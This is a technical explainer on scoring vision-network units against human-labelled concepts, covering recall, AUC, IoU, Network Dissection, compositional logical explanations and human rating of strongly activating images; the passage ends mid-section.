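# Recall and AUC scores for matching vision neurons to human-labelled concepts

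## How a unit's activations are compared with concept labels

An image-recognition network passes a picture through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the ones it receives. Training determines how each layer does this, and nobody assigns a meaning to any single number. Some of the numbers still rise when a particular thing, such as a lamp or a dog, is in the picture, and researchers then call that part of the network a lamp detector or a dog detector. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, counted six lamp detectors in one layer of a network trained only to name scenes, with labels such as "bedroom" and "art gallery".

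Claims that a unit detects a concept belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network by what its parts do. Researchers use these claims to compare networks and to find ones that rely on accidental associations in their training images. Such a claim is easy to make on weak evidence, because a set of striking examples leaves out the images that would count against the claim. Scores such as recall and AUC instead compare how strongly a unit responds to many images with whether those images show the concept. They make this comparison in different ways, so the same unit can score near perfect on one and near zero on another.

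### Units, maps and labels

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as any part of a network that produces a single number, called its activation, for an input. A unit can be a neuron, a weighted sum of neurons, or a feature of a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network that splits a layer's activity into separate components.

Much of the work on vision concerns convolutional neural networks (CNNs), whose layers slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces one channel, which gives a grid of numbers per image, called the activation map, with one number for each location. In the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, a 2012 network that many of these studies examine, the map is 13 by 13, so each channel yields 169 numbers per image.

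To get from the map to one number, researchers pool it, either by taking the largest value or by averaging:

average-pooled activation = (sum of the activations at all locations) / (number of locations)

Whether a unit's activation map is reduced to its maximum or its average can change which of two images counts as stronger. Suppose a small lamp gives an activation of 10 at two of the 169 locations and 0 elsewhere, while a plain wall gives 0.5 everywhere. The lamp is stronger by maximum (10 against 0.5), but the wall is stronger by average (0.5 against 0.12). INVERT, the labelling method introduced in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023), uses the average by default. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024), which tests descriptions of units on generated images, also uses the average. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues,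 2017) compares the map with labels pixel by pixel, without pooling.

The probing dataset is the set of images used for the comparison. Bykov and colleagues use the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each class has 50 of these images, so its concept frequency, or share of the probing dataset, is 0.1%. They add 473 broader categories from a dictionary of word meanings, so one photograph can have several labels.

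A concept label is 1 if an image shows the concept and 0 if it does not. Labels may come from a dataset's own annotations, paid raters, another model's predictions, or the prompt used to generate an image. When several raters judge the same image, the label is initially the share who see the concept, which Oikarinen and colleagues round to 1 if it is at least one half. As Bau and colleagues point out, a unit may match a concept that people understand but that is missing from the labels, and it will then score badly.

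With the images in a fixed order, the unit's activations and the concept labels form two lists of equal length. If the labels are per pixel, the entries are pixels rather than images. Oikarinen and colleagues express the evaluations of 19 earlier studies in this form, with every score a function of the two lists. They illustrate it with six pictures of animals and a unit that responds to pets. They specify only which images make the unit fire, so the activations in the table below are invented.

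| Image | Activation | Fires | "dog" | "pet" | "animal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| cat | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| dog | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| bear | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| monkey | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| flamingo | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

### Firing, and the scores that count it

The simplest comparison converts each activation to a yes or no, like the concept labels. It sets a threshold so that a chosen share of the inputs, usually written α, has activations at or above it. The unit counts as firing on those inputs and not on the rest. In the example, α is one half, and a threshold of 0.5 selects that share.

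The values of α used in practice are far smaller, and they vary widely. Bau and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.5% of all map locations in the dataset exceed it. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, take the 60 images out of 721,536 that activate a unit most strongly, which is less than 0.01%. Oikarinen and colleagues tune α, usually choosing the value that works best for each score on a small held-out set of units.

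Every image now falls into one of four cells:

| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| Unit fires | A | B |
| Unit does not fire | C | D |

For "dog", A is 2 (the two dogs), B is 1 (the cat), C is 0 and D is 3. These counts give four scores.

| Score | Formula | "dog" | "pet" | "animal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | A / (A + B) | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Precision | A / (A + C) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
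| IoU | A / (A + B + C) | 0.67 | 1 | 0.5 |
| F1 | 2A / (2A + B + C) | 0.80 | 1 | 0.67 |

Recall is the share of the unit's firing images that show the concept. Precision is the share of the images showing the concept on which the unit fires. IoU (intersection over union) is the number of images where the unit fires and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision. If a unit fires on exactly the images that show pets, the correct label, "pet", gets a perfect score on all four measures, but "animal" also gets perfect recall and "dog" also gets perfect precision.

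The scores are not independent of one another. Both recall and precision have A on top, so

precision = recall × (share of images on which the unit fires) / (concept frequency)

For "dog" that is 0.67 × 0.5 / 0.33 = 1. IoU depends on recall and precision through 1/IoU = 1/recall + 1/precision − 1, so it is high only when both are high. Oikarinen and colleagues show that F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), which always rises when IoU rises, so F1 and IoU rank any set of candidate concepts in the same order.

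The threshold also limits how high some of these scores can be, whatever the unit responds to. If the unit can fire on only 1% of the images and the concept appears in 10% of them, neither recall nor IoU can exceed 0.1. More generally, IoU can be no higher than the smaller of the two shares divided by the larger. A low IoU may therefore mean that the unit and the concept are only weakly related, or just that the threshold was too strict for such a common concept.

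### Scores that compare pairs of images

A yes-or-no threshold discards the order of the activations on either side of it. The alternative is to draw pairs of images and measure how often the two lists, activations and concept labels, agree on which image ranks higher. This measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of true cases a classifier correctly identifies against the share of false ones it wrongly accepts as its threshold moves. The area under it equals the chance that a random true case ranks above a random false one. There are two ways to set up this comparison with two lists.

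In the AUC, firing divides the images into two groups and the concept score does the ranking. Take every pair of one firing and one non-firing image:

AUC = (pairs in which the firing image has the higher concept score + half the tied pairs) / (all such pairs)

The example has 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of one firing and one non-firing image. For "dog", each of the two firing dog images has a higher label than all three non-firing images, which gives 6 points. The firing cat image has label 0, as do the non-firing bear, monkey and flamingo images, so its three ties add 1.5 points. The AUC is 7.5/9, or about 0.83. For "pet", the AUC is 1. For "animal", every label is 1, so every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.5, which is chance level.

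When the labels are only 0 or 1, the AUC reduces to a formula in the four cells:

AUC = ½ × (1 + recall − C / (C + D))

The AUC corrects recall for how often the concept also appears in images where the unit is inactive. "Animal" has a recall of 1 but an AUC of 0.5 because it is present in every image, whether or not the unit is active. The AUC still needs a threshold on the activations, and it makes full use of the ranking of images by concept score only when those scores are graded, such as the fraction of raters who saw a dog.

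The inverse AUC swaps the roles. The label divides the images and the activation does the ranking:

inverse AUC = (pairs in which the image with the concept has the higher activation + half the tied pairs) / (all pairs of one image with the concept and one without)

For "dog" there are 2 × 4 = 8 pairs. The dog at 0.9 ranks above all four non-dogs. The dog at 0.7 ranks above the bear, the monkey and the flamingo but below the cat at 0.8, so the score is 7/8. For "pet" all nine pairs are ordered correctly and the score is 1. If the cat's activation had been 0.6, both concepts would have scored 1. For "animal" the inverse AUC is undefined, because every image has the concept and there are no pairs to compare. The calculation uses no activation threshold.

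Bykov and colleagues and Kopf and colleagues use this inverse AUC, though both print the formula with a strict inequality, which gives no credit for ties. The difference is usually harmless, but it can become large when a unit's activation is exactly 0 for most images, as often happens in networks that cut off negative values. Gale and colleagues plot one AlexNet unit whose activation is 0 for about 597,000 of the 721,536 images. For a concept unrelated to that unit, more than two thirds of all pairs would be ties at zero, and the inverse AUC would be 0.5 with half credit for ties but near 0.16 under the strict formula. Both papers that use the strict formula describe 0.5 as the level of chance, which holds only where ties are rare. Average pooling reduces ties at zero because, once negative values are cut off, a single positive location in the activation map lifts its average above zero.

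The inverse AUC, read as a pairwise comparison, is also equivalent to the Mann–Whitney test statistic. This test is a standard check of whether one group of numbers tends to exceed another, and Bykov and colleagues use it to attach a p-value to each label they propose.

Another summary score is the AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. It uses each distinct concept score as a threshold, labels every image at or above it as showing the concept, and computes recall and precision. The AUPRC is the sum of the precision values, each weighted by the gain in recall since the previous threshold. For "dog", the stricter threshold gives a recall of 0.67 at a precision of 1, and the looser one, which includes all six images, gives a recall of 1 at a precision of 0.5. The sum is 0.67 × 1 + 0.33 × 0.5 = 0.83. This equals the AUC of "dog" only because the unit fires on half the images. If the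 unit fires on 1% of a large dataset, a label that applies to every image still has an AUC of 0.5, but its AUPRC falls to 0.01.

### Two conventions for the same words

The terms "recall" and "precision" come from the study of classifiers, where one list holds the truth and the other holds the predictions. When a unit's activations are compared with concept labels, either list could be treated as the truth.

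Oikarinen and colleagues treat the activations as the truth and use an explanation such as "dog" to predict when the unit will fire, which they call simulation. Recall is then the share of firing images that have the concept. One can equally treat the labels as the truth and the unit as a classifier for dogs. This swaps the two kinds of error, cells B and C. If the unit fires on a cat, that counts as a miss for the explanation "dog" in the simulation view and a false alarm for the unit in the classifier view. Recall in one view is therefore precision in the other. Oikarinen and colleagues call the choice arbitrary, and the definitions above follow theirs.

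Most older vision papers treat the unit as the classifier. Zhou and colleagues showed paid workers the 60 images that most strongly activate a unit and asked them to name the common theme and mark the images that did not fit it. They reported the share that fit as the unit's "precision", which is recall in the terms defined above. Gale and colleagues follow the same usage, with "recall", "sensitivity" and "hit rate" all meaning the share of a class that passes the threshold. Bykov and colleagues and Kopf and colleagues also treat the unit as the classifier, so what they call AUC is the inverse AUC.

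| Quantity | Oikarinen and colleagues | Papers with the unit as classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Share of firing images that show the concept | recall | precision (Zhou; Gale) |
| Share of concept images on which the unit fires | precision | recall, sensitivity, hit rate (Gale) |
| Chance that a concept image has the higher activation | inverse AUC | AUC (Bykov; Kopf) |

Gale and colleagues examine unit 1199 in AlexNet's layer fc6, which seems to respond to Monarch butterflies. Of the 60 images that activate it most strongly, 59 show a Monarch. The dataset holds 1,241 Monarch images, and the other 1,182 fall below the threshold. Under the simulation meaning of the terms, recall is therefore 0.98 (59 of 60) and precision is 0.05 (59 of 1,241). IoU is also 0.05. Their paper reports the 0.98 as precision, so a reader who assumed the simulation meaning would wrongly conclude that the unit fires on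 nearly every Monarch image.

Recall is low partly because only 60 images pass the threshold, so even a perfect butterfly unit could find no more than 60 of the 1,241 butterfly images, a recall below 0.05. Gale and colleagues also use a looser threshold, chosen to maximise informedness, which is the share of butterflies above the threshold plus the share of other images below it, minus 1. The unit's maximum informedness is 0.82, so at least 82% of butterflies must be above this threshold. But over 99% of the images above it show something else, because other images outnumber butterflies by several hundred to one. Changing only the threshold therefore lowers precision from 0.98 to below 0.01.

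They also use the term "false alarm rate" inconsistently when they apply it to that 99%. They define it as the share of other-class images that pass the threshold, but an informedness of 0.82 means that at most 18% of those images pass. The 99% must be the share of passing images that belong to other classes.

IoU avoids the problem because B and C enter its formula in the same way. In *Network Dissection*, whose main score is IoU, Bau and colleagues describe each unit as a segmentation model for the concept. This is the classifier view, but the scores would be the same under the other view. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) also takes the classifier view. It reports that a unit in a scene network reaches an IoU of 9.0% for airplanes, then also tests the unit as an airplane classifier on ImageNet photographs.

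In *Network Dissection*'s human check, raters saw 15 images with the unit's most strongly activating patches highlighted and answered yes or no to whether a phrase described most of them. This is a coarse form of recall, with one verdict on the whole group instead of 15 separate labels, and it includes no images on which the unit is inactive. Cost is a major reason checks with human raters take this form. Recall needs labels only for the few dozen images that activate each unit, whereas precision and IoU require knowing where else in the dataset the concept appears. Oikarinen and colleagues add that paying people to label everything would probably give noisy results, because any given concept is absent from most images.

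## Scoring against labelled pixels: Network Dissection

Bau and colleagues avoided most of the labelling work by reusing annotations that other research groups had collected. Their method, Network Dissection, compares every unit in a convolutional layer with every concept in one large labelled dataset and names each unit after the concept with the highest IoU. Nobody has to look at the images again once they are labelled, so the method can score all the units in a layer instead of a few striking ones.

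### The Broden dataset

The labels come from Broden (the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset), which merges five image collections. A program adds the colour labels by giving each pixel one of eleven common colour names.

| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept | Source | A label covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | ADE | whole image |
| Object | 584 | 491 | ADE, Pascal-Context | pixels |
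| Part | 234 | 854 | ADE, Pascal-Part | pixels |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | OpenSurfaces | pixels |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | Describable Textures Dataset | whole image |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | generated | pixels |

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the same method, gives the total as 1,197 concepts. The rows above add up to 1,376, possibly because some words count in more than one category.

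To merge the collections, Bau and colleagues combined labels that share a synonym, ignored positional words such as "left", and dropped any concept with fewer than 10 images. One pixel can carry several labels. A black pixel that Pascal-Part marks as "left front cat leg" counts in Broden as "cat", "leg" and "black", so it can add to a unit's score for any of these concepts.

### From activation map to detector

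To score a unit, Bau and colleagues run every Broden image through the network and collect the unit's activation maps. They then set the unit's threshold so that only the top 0.5% of locations across all the maps exceed it. Because each unit has its own threshold, a unit with large activations fires no more often than a unit with small ones.

Network Dissection enlarges each map so that it can be compared with the label mask, because a map may have only 13 by 13 numbers while the mask has a value at every pixel. It uses bilinear interpolation, which fills in each new value as a weighted average of its nearest neighbours. Each original number is placed at the centre of its receptive field, the patch of the image that can influence that number. Pixels whose interpolated value reaches the threshold count as firing. Because the threshold comes from the coarse maps, the share of pixels that fire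 is close to 0.5% but need not equal it.

Network Dissection scores a unit against a concept by their IoU over pixels, summing the intersections and unions over the images before dividing. The result can differ from the average of the per-image IoUs. Suppose a unit fires on 200 pixels of one image, and 100 of them fall on a lamp that covers 300 pixels. In a second image, which has no lamp, it fires on 600 pixels. The first image has an IoU of 100/400, or 0.25, and the second has 0, so the average is 0.125. The pooled score is 100/1,000, or 0.10. Each pixel where the unit fires outside a lamp adds to the union and lowers the score, even in images that nobody would pick as examples.

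Bau and colleagues compute the sums using only images that have at least one label from the concept's category. Texture photographs, for instance, may have no object labels, so including them could wrongly count a lamp as absent. The excluded images could only have added pixels where the neuron fires but the concept isn't labelled, so excluding them can raise an IoU but never lower it.

A unit is a detector if its IoU with some concept exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass this threshold, the unit is labelled with the highest-scoring one. Bau and colleagues summarise a layer by counting the different concepts its units detect, so ten lamp units add one to the count. They call this count the number of unique detectors.

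### What an IoU of 0.04 requires

How demanding the cut-off is depends on how much of the images the concept covers. Write f for the share of pixels on which the unit fires and c for the share that shows the concept. The ceiling on IoU is again the smaller share divided by the larger. If the unit has nothing to do with the concept, the expected overlap is f × c, which gives

chance IoU ≈ fc / (f + c − fc)

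The recall needed to reach 0.04 follows from the same quantities and equals 0.04 × (f + c) / (1.04 × f). With f at 0.5%, the figures are these:

| Concept covers | Highest possible IoU | Chance IoU | Recall needed for 0.04 | Precision needed for 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of pixels | 0.20 | 0.0008 | 5% | 23% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.0025 | 8% | 8% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.0046 | 42% | 4% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.0048 | 81% | 4% |
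| 12.5% | 0.04 | 0.0048 | 100% | 4% |
| 20% | 0.025 | 0.0049 | out of reach | out of reach |

A unit cannot reach the 0.04 cut-off for a concept that covers more than 12.5% or less than 0.02% of the pixels, however closely its firing matches the concept. Between these limits, the more pixels a concept covers, the larger the share of the unit's firing pixels that must show it. If the concept covers 0.5% of the pixels, a unit can be matched to it even when 92% of the unit's firing pixels show something else. If it covers 10%, more than four fifths of the firing pixels must show it.

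This treats the six categories unequally. Each pixel has one of eleven colours, so an average colour covers about 9% of pixels, and a unit needs a recall of about 74% to become its detector. A colour that covers more than 12.5% of pixels can never have a detector. An average scene covers about 0.2% of the pixels in images with scene labels (assuming one scene per image), so a recall of about 5% is enough.

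These figures assume that the unit fires on 0.5% of the pixels in the images that enter the sums. The threshold fixes that share over the whole of Broden, so the share can differ within a category. If a unit fires on 1% of the pixels in the images with material labels, it can reach 0.04 for a material that covers up to 25% of them. If it fires on 0.25%, the limit falls to about 6%. The concept's share also has to be measured within those images, where it is larger than in the whole dataset.

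The chance level never exceeds 0.005 when f is 0.5%, so a detector at the cut-off scores at least eight times that level. This comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the chance level applies to a concept chosen in advance. Network Dissection instead picks the best of 1,197 concepts, and a unit may overlap by luck with one that has only a dozen images. A better baseline would run the same search on units that there is no particular reason to expect to be meaningful, and the study's best-known experiment comes close to that.

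### Rotating the units

Before 2017 it was unclear whether single units were the right things to label. Szegedy and colleagues had reported in 2013 that random weighted sums of units seemed as easy to interpret as the units themselves. If so, labelling a unit would reveal little about how the network organises what it has learned, because almost any mixture of units could be labelled too.

Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. The 256 activations at one location form a point in a space with 256 axes, one for each unit. The researchers rotated these axes at random, so that each new unit was a weighted sum of all the old ones, and ran Network Dissection on the result. The next layer can undo the rotation, so no information is lost and the network can classify images exactly as before. The number of unique detectors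 fell by 80%, though it should have stayed about the same if random directions were as interpretable as the original units. Rotating the axes only part of the way produced smaller drops.

In the longer account, Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and found a drop in both. They also checked that a network can learn from rotated activations. They took a scene network with 50.3% accuracy and reinitialised and retrained the layers above the rotation, which raised accuracy to 51.7%. The same retraining without the rotation raised it to 51.9%.

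The result is good evidence that the labels are not just a product of searching through many concepts. But the rotated layer still had about a fifth as many unique detectors, so the search can find some matches without any special alignment. A unit that barely passes the 0.04 threshold may match its concept no better than a random mixture of units would. Zhou and colleagues also point to mixtures that look convincing but score badly. For example, the images that most strongly activate one rotated "head" detector look highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset is lower than that of the best single unit.

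Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) later narrowed the finding in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, tracing the special status of single units to the activation function, the operation a layer applies to each unit separately. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Reordering the units or multiplying each by a positive number gives the same result before ReLU as after it. This is not true of rotations in general, so ReLU ties the computation to the original axes. Without an activation function, the next layer's weights can undo any invertible mixing of the units, so nothing in the architecture favours one set of axes.

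Godfrey and colleagues then ran the rotation experiment on three networks trained on ImageNet. In an ordinary ResNet-50, which is much deeper than AlexNet, interpretability fell as the rotation increased. It did not fall in a ResNet-50 without the ReLU at the output of each block, and it rose in a ConvNeXt, which also has no activation function there. Before any rotation, these last two networks also had far fewer units that matched a concept. The 80% drop therefore depends on the kind of layer, and a label on a single unit means less where no activation function acts on the units.

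### Layers, architectures and training

Bau and colleagues also used the number of unique detectors to compare networks. In AlexNet, colour and texture detectors dominate the first two convolutional layers, and more object and part detectors appear in the fifth. Among architectures, ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than those trained on ImageNet objects, perhaps because a scene contains many objects that help to identify it.

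The training task also affected which detectors a network developed. Networks that learned without human labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from images, developed many texture detectors and few object detectors. A network trained to add colour to grey images had almost no colour detectors, as expected, since its input contained no colour. Batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations during training, reduced the number of detectors without reducing accuracy. Bau and colleagues suggest that it lets the network rotate the axes of its internal representations more easily.

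The ranking may partly reflect network size, since a layer with more units has more chances to match a new concept. When Bau and colleagues widened AlexNet's fifth layer from 256 to 768 units, it gained many detectors while its accuracy hardly changed, though widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few new concepts. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the count might favour large networks. Dividing it by the number of units puts VGG first instead of ResNet, so ResNet is the most interpretable architecture by only one of two reasonable ways to count.

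### Low scores, one threshold and a fixed list

The philosopher Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, finds Network Dissection's results much weaker than its reputation suggests. Even the best units shown have an IoU of about 0.30, and Bau and colleagues do not explain why a cut-off of 0.04 should be enough. In ResNet, only a small fraction of units pass even that cut-off, and only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit. Some concepts match too many units, with up to 37 for "airplane". He adds that overlap alone does not show that the network uses a unit to recognise the concept, which needs to be tested by removing units.

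If the firing area and the concept area are equal in size, an IoU of 0.30 means that 46% of each lies inside the other, a closer match than Freiesleben's reading of "only to 30%" suggests. Coarse maps also limit the score. If a unit fired on every airplane and on nothing else, but in a patch that contained the whole airplane and was twice as wide and twice as high, its recall and precision over images would be perfect, yet its IoU would be 0.25. Both a blurred outline and a wrong concept lower IoU, so you can't tell from a low score alone which is the cause.

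Blurring is a poor explanation for scores near the cut-off, though. For the same perfect airplane unit to score 0.04, its patch would have to be five times as wide and five times as tall as the airplane. A unit at 0.04 more probably fires on many things besides its concept, or misses most instances of it. Freiesleben's objection holds for these low scores, and it applies to everyday use of the method, in which a unit at 0.05 gets a name like "lamp" just as a unit at 0.25 does. The 37 airplane units are a weaker objection, since several units can respond to different views of one object, and Zhou and colleagues observe that detectors for the same category respond most strongly to different images.

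Bau and colleagues state that a different cut-off changes how many detectors each network has, but that "relative orderings remain stable". They give no counts at other cut-offs. Even if they are right, a stable ordering supports only comparisons between networks, such as ranking ResNet above AlexNet. It is not evidence that a particular unit in either network detects lamps.

The ordering claim also concerns the IoU cut-off, not the activation threshold, which does affect the labels. Zhou and colleagues varied the firing share from 0.25% to 4%. At shares below 0.5%, the method missed some objects. At larger shares, it labelled more units as detectors of colours, textures and large regions. For example, a unit that seemed to respond to paintings and another that seemed to respond to horses were both labelled "brown" detectors. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a strict threshold is needed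 to show what is specific about a unit.

The ceiling on IoU suggests another reason for the shift. When a unit fires on 0.5% of pixels, an average colour cannot score above about 0.055, but at 4% it can score up to 0.44. Loosening the threshold therefore allows common concepts that had almost no chance before to become the label, whatever the unit responds to. A strict threshold instead favours concepts that cover about as little of the images as the firing pixels do. The inverse AUC, which uses no activation threshold, can select yet another label for the same unit.

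Network Dissection is also limited to the concepts labelled in Broden. Zhou and colleagues point out that a unit might detect something Broden does not include, such as the corner of a room. A unit may also be more specific than any label. If it responds only to the legs of wooden stools, it misses nearly all the pixels labelled "chair" and scores badly on that concept. In the fourth layer of the scene-trained AlexNet, the method labelled one unit "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines", which was probably the better description but was not one of the available labels. Kopf and colleagues note that the method also needs datasets with segmentation masks, which mark the pixels of each object, and that it is mainly suited to convolutional units.

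### Combining concepts with logic

Some units match no single label because they respond to several things. Bau and colleagues show a GoogLeNet unit that fires on both horses and dogs. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) keeps the activation threshold and IoU of Network Dissection but replaces the single concept with a logical formula. The formula joins concepts with AND, OR and NOT, which act on the masks pixel by pixel. For example, "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" covers every pixel labelled as water or river except the blue ones.

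There are far too many possible formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas used beam search. They started with the ten best single concepts, extended each with every combination of operator and further concept, kept the ten best results, and repeated until the formulas reached a chosen length. They applied this to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, with 1,105 concepts from the ADE part of Broden. The average IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts.

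Network Dissection labels unit 106 a "bullring" detector, with an IoU of 0.05. A formula combining three concepts reaches 0.12, and one combining ten reaches 0.17. The ten-concept formula includes pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and similar places but excludes football fields, so the unit appears to respond to sports grounds in general. "Bullring" was the best single label available, but it was misleading about what the unit detects.

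Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units with their ten-concept formulas and judged that 69% had learned some meaningful combination. The other 31% were polysemantic, meaning they fired for at least some unrelated concepts. Of the 88 meaningful units, 28 had formulas whose words have no obvious connection. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" makes sense only once one sees that all three contain vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. The formula can describe the unit without that label, but a person has to look at the images to work out what it stands for.

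A higher IoU is weak evidence that a longer formula is a better description. The set of formulas with up to ten concepts includes all the shorter ones, so the best score in it can only be equal or higher. The condition for improvement is also easy to meet. Suppose the new concept does not overlap the existing formula. Adding it with OR raises the IoU whenever

(its pixels where the unit fires) / (its pixels where the unit does not fire) > current IoU

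A concept can reach an IoU of 0.059 with about six firing pixels for every hundred non-firing ones. An unrelated concept would have about half a pixel per hundred, so noise should not often pass. A weak association can pass, and the search tries over a thousand concepts at each step. It also chooses and scores each formula on the same images, so some of the gain may be overfitting. In the scores' favour, they predict something outside the search. The network classified scenes more accurately on inputs where a unit with a high IoU was firing, though the correlation was modest (0.31).

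Beam search may also miss the best formula, because it discards combinations that score poorly at first. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, give the first method guaranteed to find the highest IoU, under the usual restrictions on how formulas are built. It separates pixels that carry one label from pixels that carry several. It calculates the effect of joining two concepts exactly from the counts for pixels with one label, and calculates upper and lower bounds for the others. The search can then discard a partial formula when nothing built from it could beat the best one found so far.

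Comparison with the exact method shows that, when concepts overlap, between 10% and 40% of the formulas from beam search do not have the highest possible IoU. Overlap is normal in Broden, where the same pixel can be labelled both "cat" and "black". Some published descriptions of units may therefore fall short even by the measure their authors chose. The exact method only identifies the formula with the highest IoU, so the doubts about long formulas remain.

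### Looking below the strongest activations

Both Network Dissection and the formulas of Mu and Andreas describe a unit by the top 0.5% of its activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) asked what the lower activations correspond to. They divided each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges with K-means, a standard method for grouping similar values, and searched for the best formula of up to three concepts for each range, counting a pixel as firing only if its activation lay within that range.

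They also report recall over pixels, which they call activation coverage, and precision over pixels, which they call detection accuracy. The table gives averages for a ResNet-18. The last column shows how often they judged a range to be "unspecialized", meaning its formula was one of a few generic ones that recur across units.

| | IoU | Recall | Precision | Unspecialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection, top 0.5% | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.15 | |
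| Mu and Andreas, top 0.5% | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.18 | |
| Range 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 93% |
| Range 2 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 37% |
| Range 3 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 1% |
| Range 4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0% |
| Range 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0% |

The lowest range has by far the highest IoU but the least meaningful formulas, which are typically unions of colours such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey". La Rosa and colleagues got formulas of this kind for every range when they ran the same search on untrained networks, so they regard them as the search's default result for random activations. A meaningless match can score this well because large masks overlap by chance. Two unrelated masks that each cover 40% of the pixels have an expected IoU of 0.25, which would be among the best scores that Network Dissection reports for the top 0.5% of activations. Scores from different ranges,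 or from studies with different thresholds, are therefore not comparable unless one knows how much area the unit and the concept cover.

The first row shows that, on average, only 14% of the pixels where a unit fires carry the label that Network Dissection gives it. The share can be this low even when the few dozen images that activate a unit most strongly all show the same thing, because the top 0.5% of locations in a large dataset also includes locations from many other images.

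La Rosa and colleagues describe a pattern above the default ranges that they call progressive specialisation. Lower activations tend to match general concepts such as buildings or sky, and higher ones specific objects, often with the lower activations surrounding the object in the image. Other units match unrelated concepts at different activation strengths, such as one that matches windmills, closets and amusement parks. Counting all five ranges, La Rosa and colleagues judged about 85% of 128 units to be polysemantic, though they warn that these judgements are subjective. Mu and Andreas found 31% among the highest activations. The higher figure is partly a result of the counting rule, which treats a unit as polysemantic unless the formulas for all five ranges are related, including ranges where the formula is usually a default.

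They add a test that does not depend on overlap alone. It hides everything in an image except the regions the label covers, then measures how similar the unit's activation pattern remains, with 1 meaning unchanged. Labels from Network Dissection averaged 0.62, and the formulas of Mu and Andreas averaged 0.57. The difference is small compared with the spread between units, but it gives no sign that longer formulas, which raise IoU, identify more of what drives the unit.

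### Replacing the fixed list of labels

All these methods still need a dataset in which people have outlined every concept. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) removes that requirement. The user writes a list of concepts, and an open-vocabulary segmentation model, which can outline things from their names alone, draws the masks. The search for formulas then proceeds as before, with five activation ranges and up to three concepts per formula. If the results suggest that a concept is missing, the user can add it and generate new masks. Separate lists can cover different levels of detail, such as whole objects in one and their parts in another.

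They compared three sources of masks on 512 units of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes: human annotation, a segmentation model limited to its training classes, and their own open-vocabulary method. For the highest range of activations, the average IoU was 0.070 with human masks, 0.065 with the limited model and 0.079 with the open-vocabulary method. For the lowest range, it was 0.219, 0.215 and 0.212, respectively. Machine-made masks can therefore replace human ones with little change in the average score, at least on a dataset whose concepts people had already listed.

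The slightly higher IoU at the top of the range is not proof that the new masks are more accurate, because some of the segmentation model's mistakes may resemble those of the network under study, which would also raise the overlap. The "open vocabulary" lets the user probe for new concepts, such as the corner of a room, but only if the user lists them. The model assigns every pixel the most likely concept from each list, so an object the user left out may be labelled as the most similar concept on the list.

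## Asking people whether the strongest images show the concept

People can recognise a theme that nobody has listed in advance, whereas a segmentation model can outline only listed concepts. But people are slower and cost money, so researchers usually show them only the images that activate a unit most strongly. Raters either describe what these images have in common or say whether a given phrase fits. The share of the images that fit is the unit's recall when the firing threshold is set at the lowest activation among the images shown.

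### Sixty images, marked one by one

Zhou and colleagues, whose 2014 study found the six lamp detectors, gave this task to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The workers saw only the part of each image that activated the unit. To estimate the size of that part, the researchers placed a random patch of 11 by 11 pixels at about 5,000 positions in turn on each strongly activating image and recorded how much the activation changed. In the last pooling layer of the scene network, the region that affected a unit's activation averaged 72 pixels across, although the architecture allows up to 195. A worker shown a masked bedroom photograph might see little besides a lamp.

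Each worker named the theme of a unit's 60 images, marked the images that didn't fit, and placed the theme in one of six groups, ranging from simple shapes and colours to whole scenes. The task included three images with strongly negative scores for the unit, and workers could submit it only after rejecting all three.

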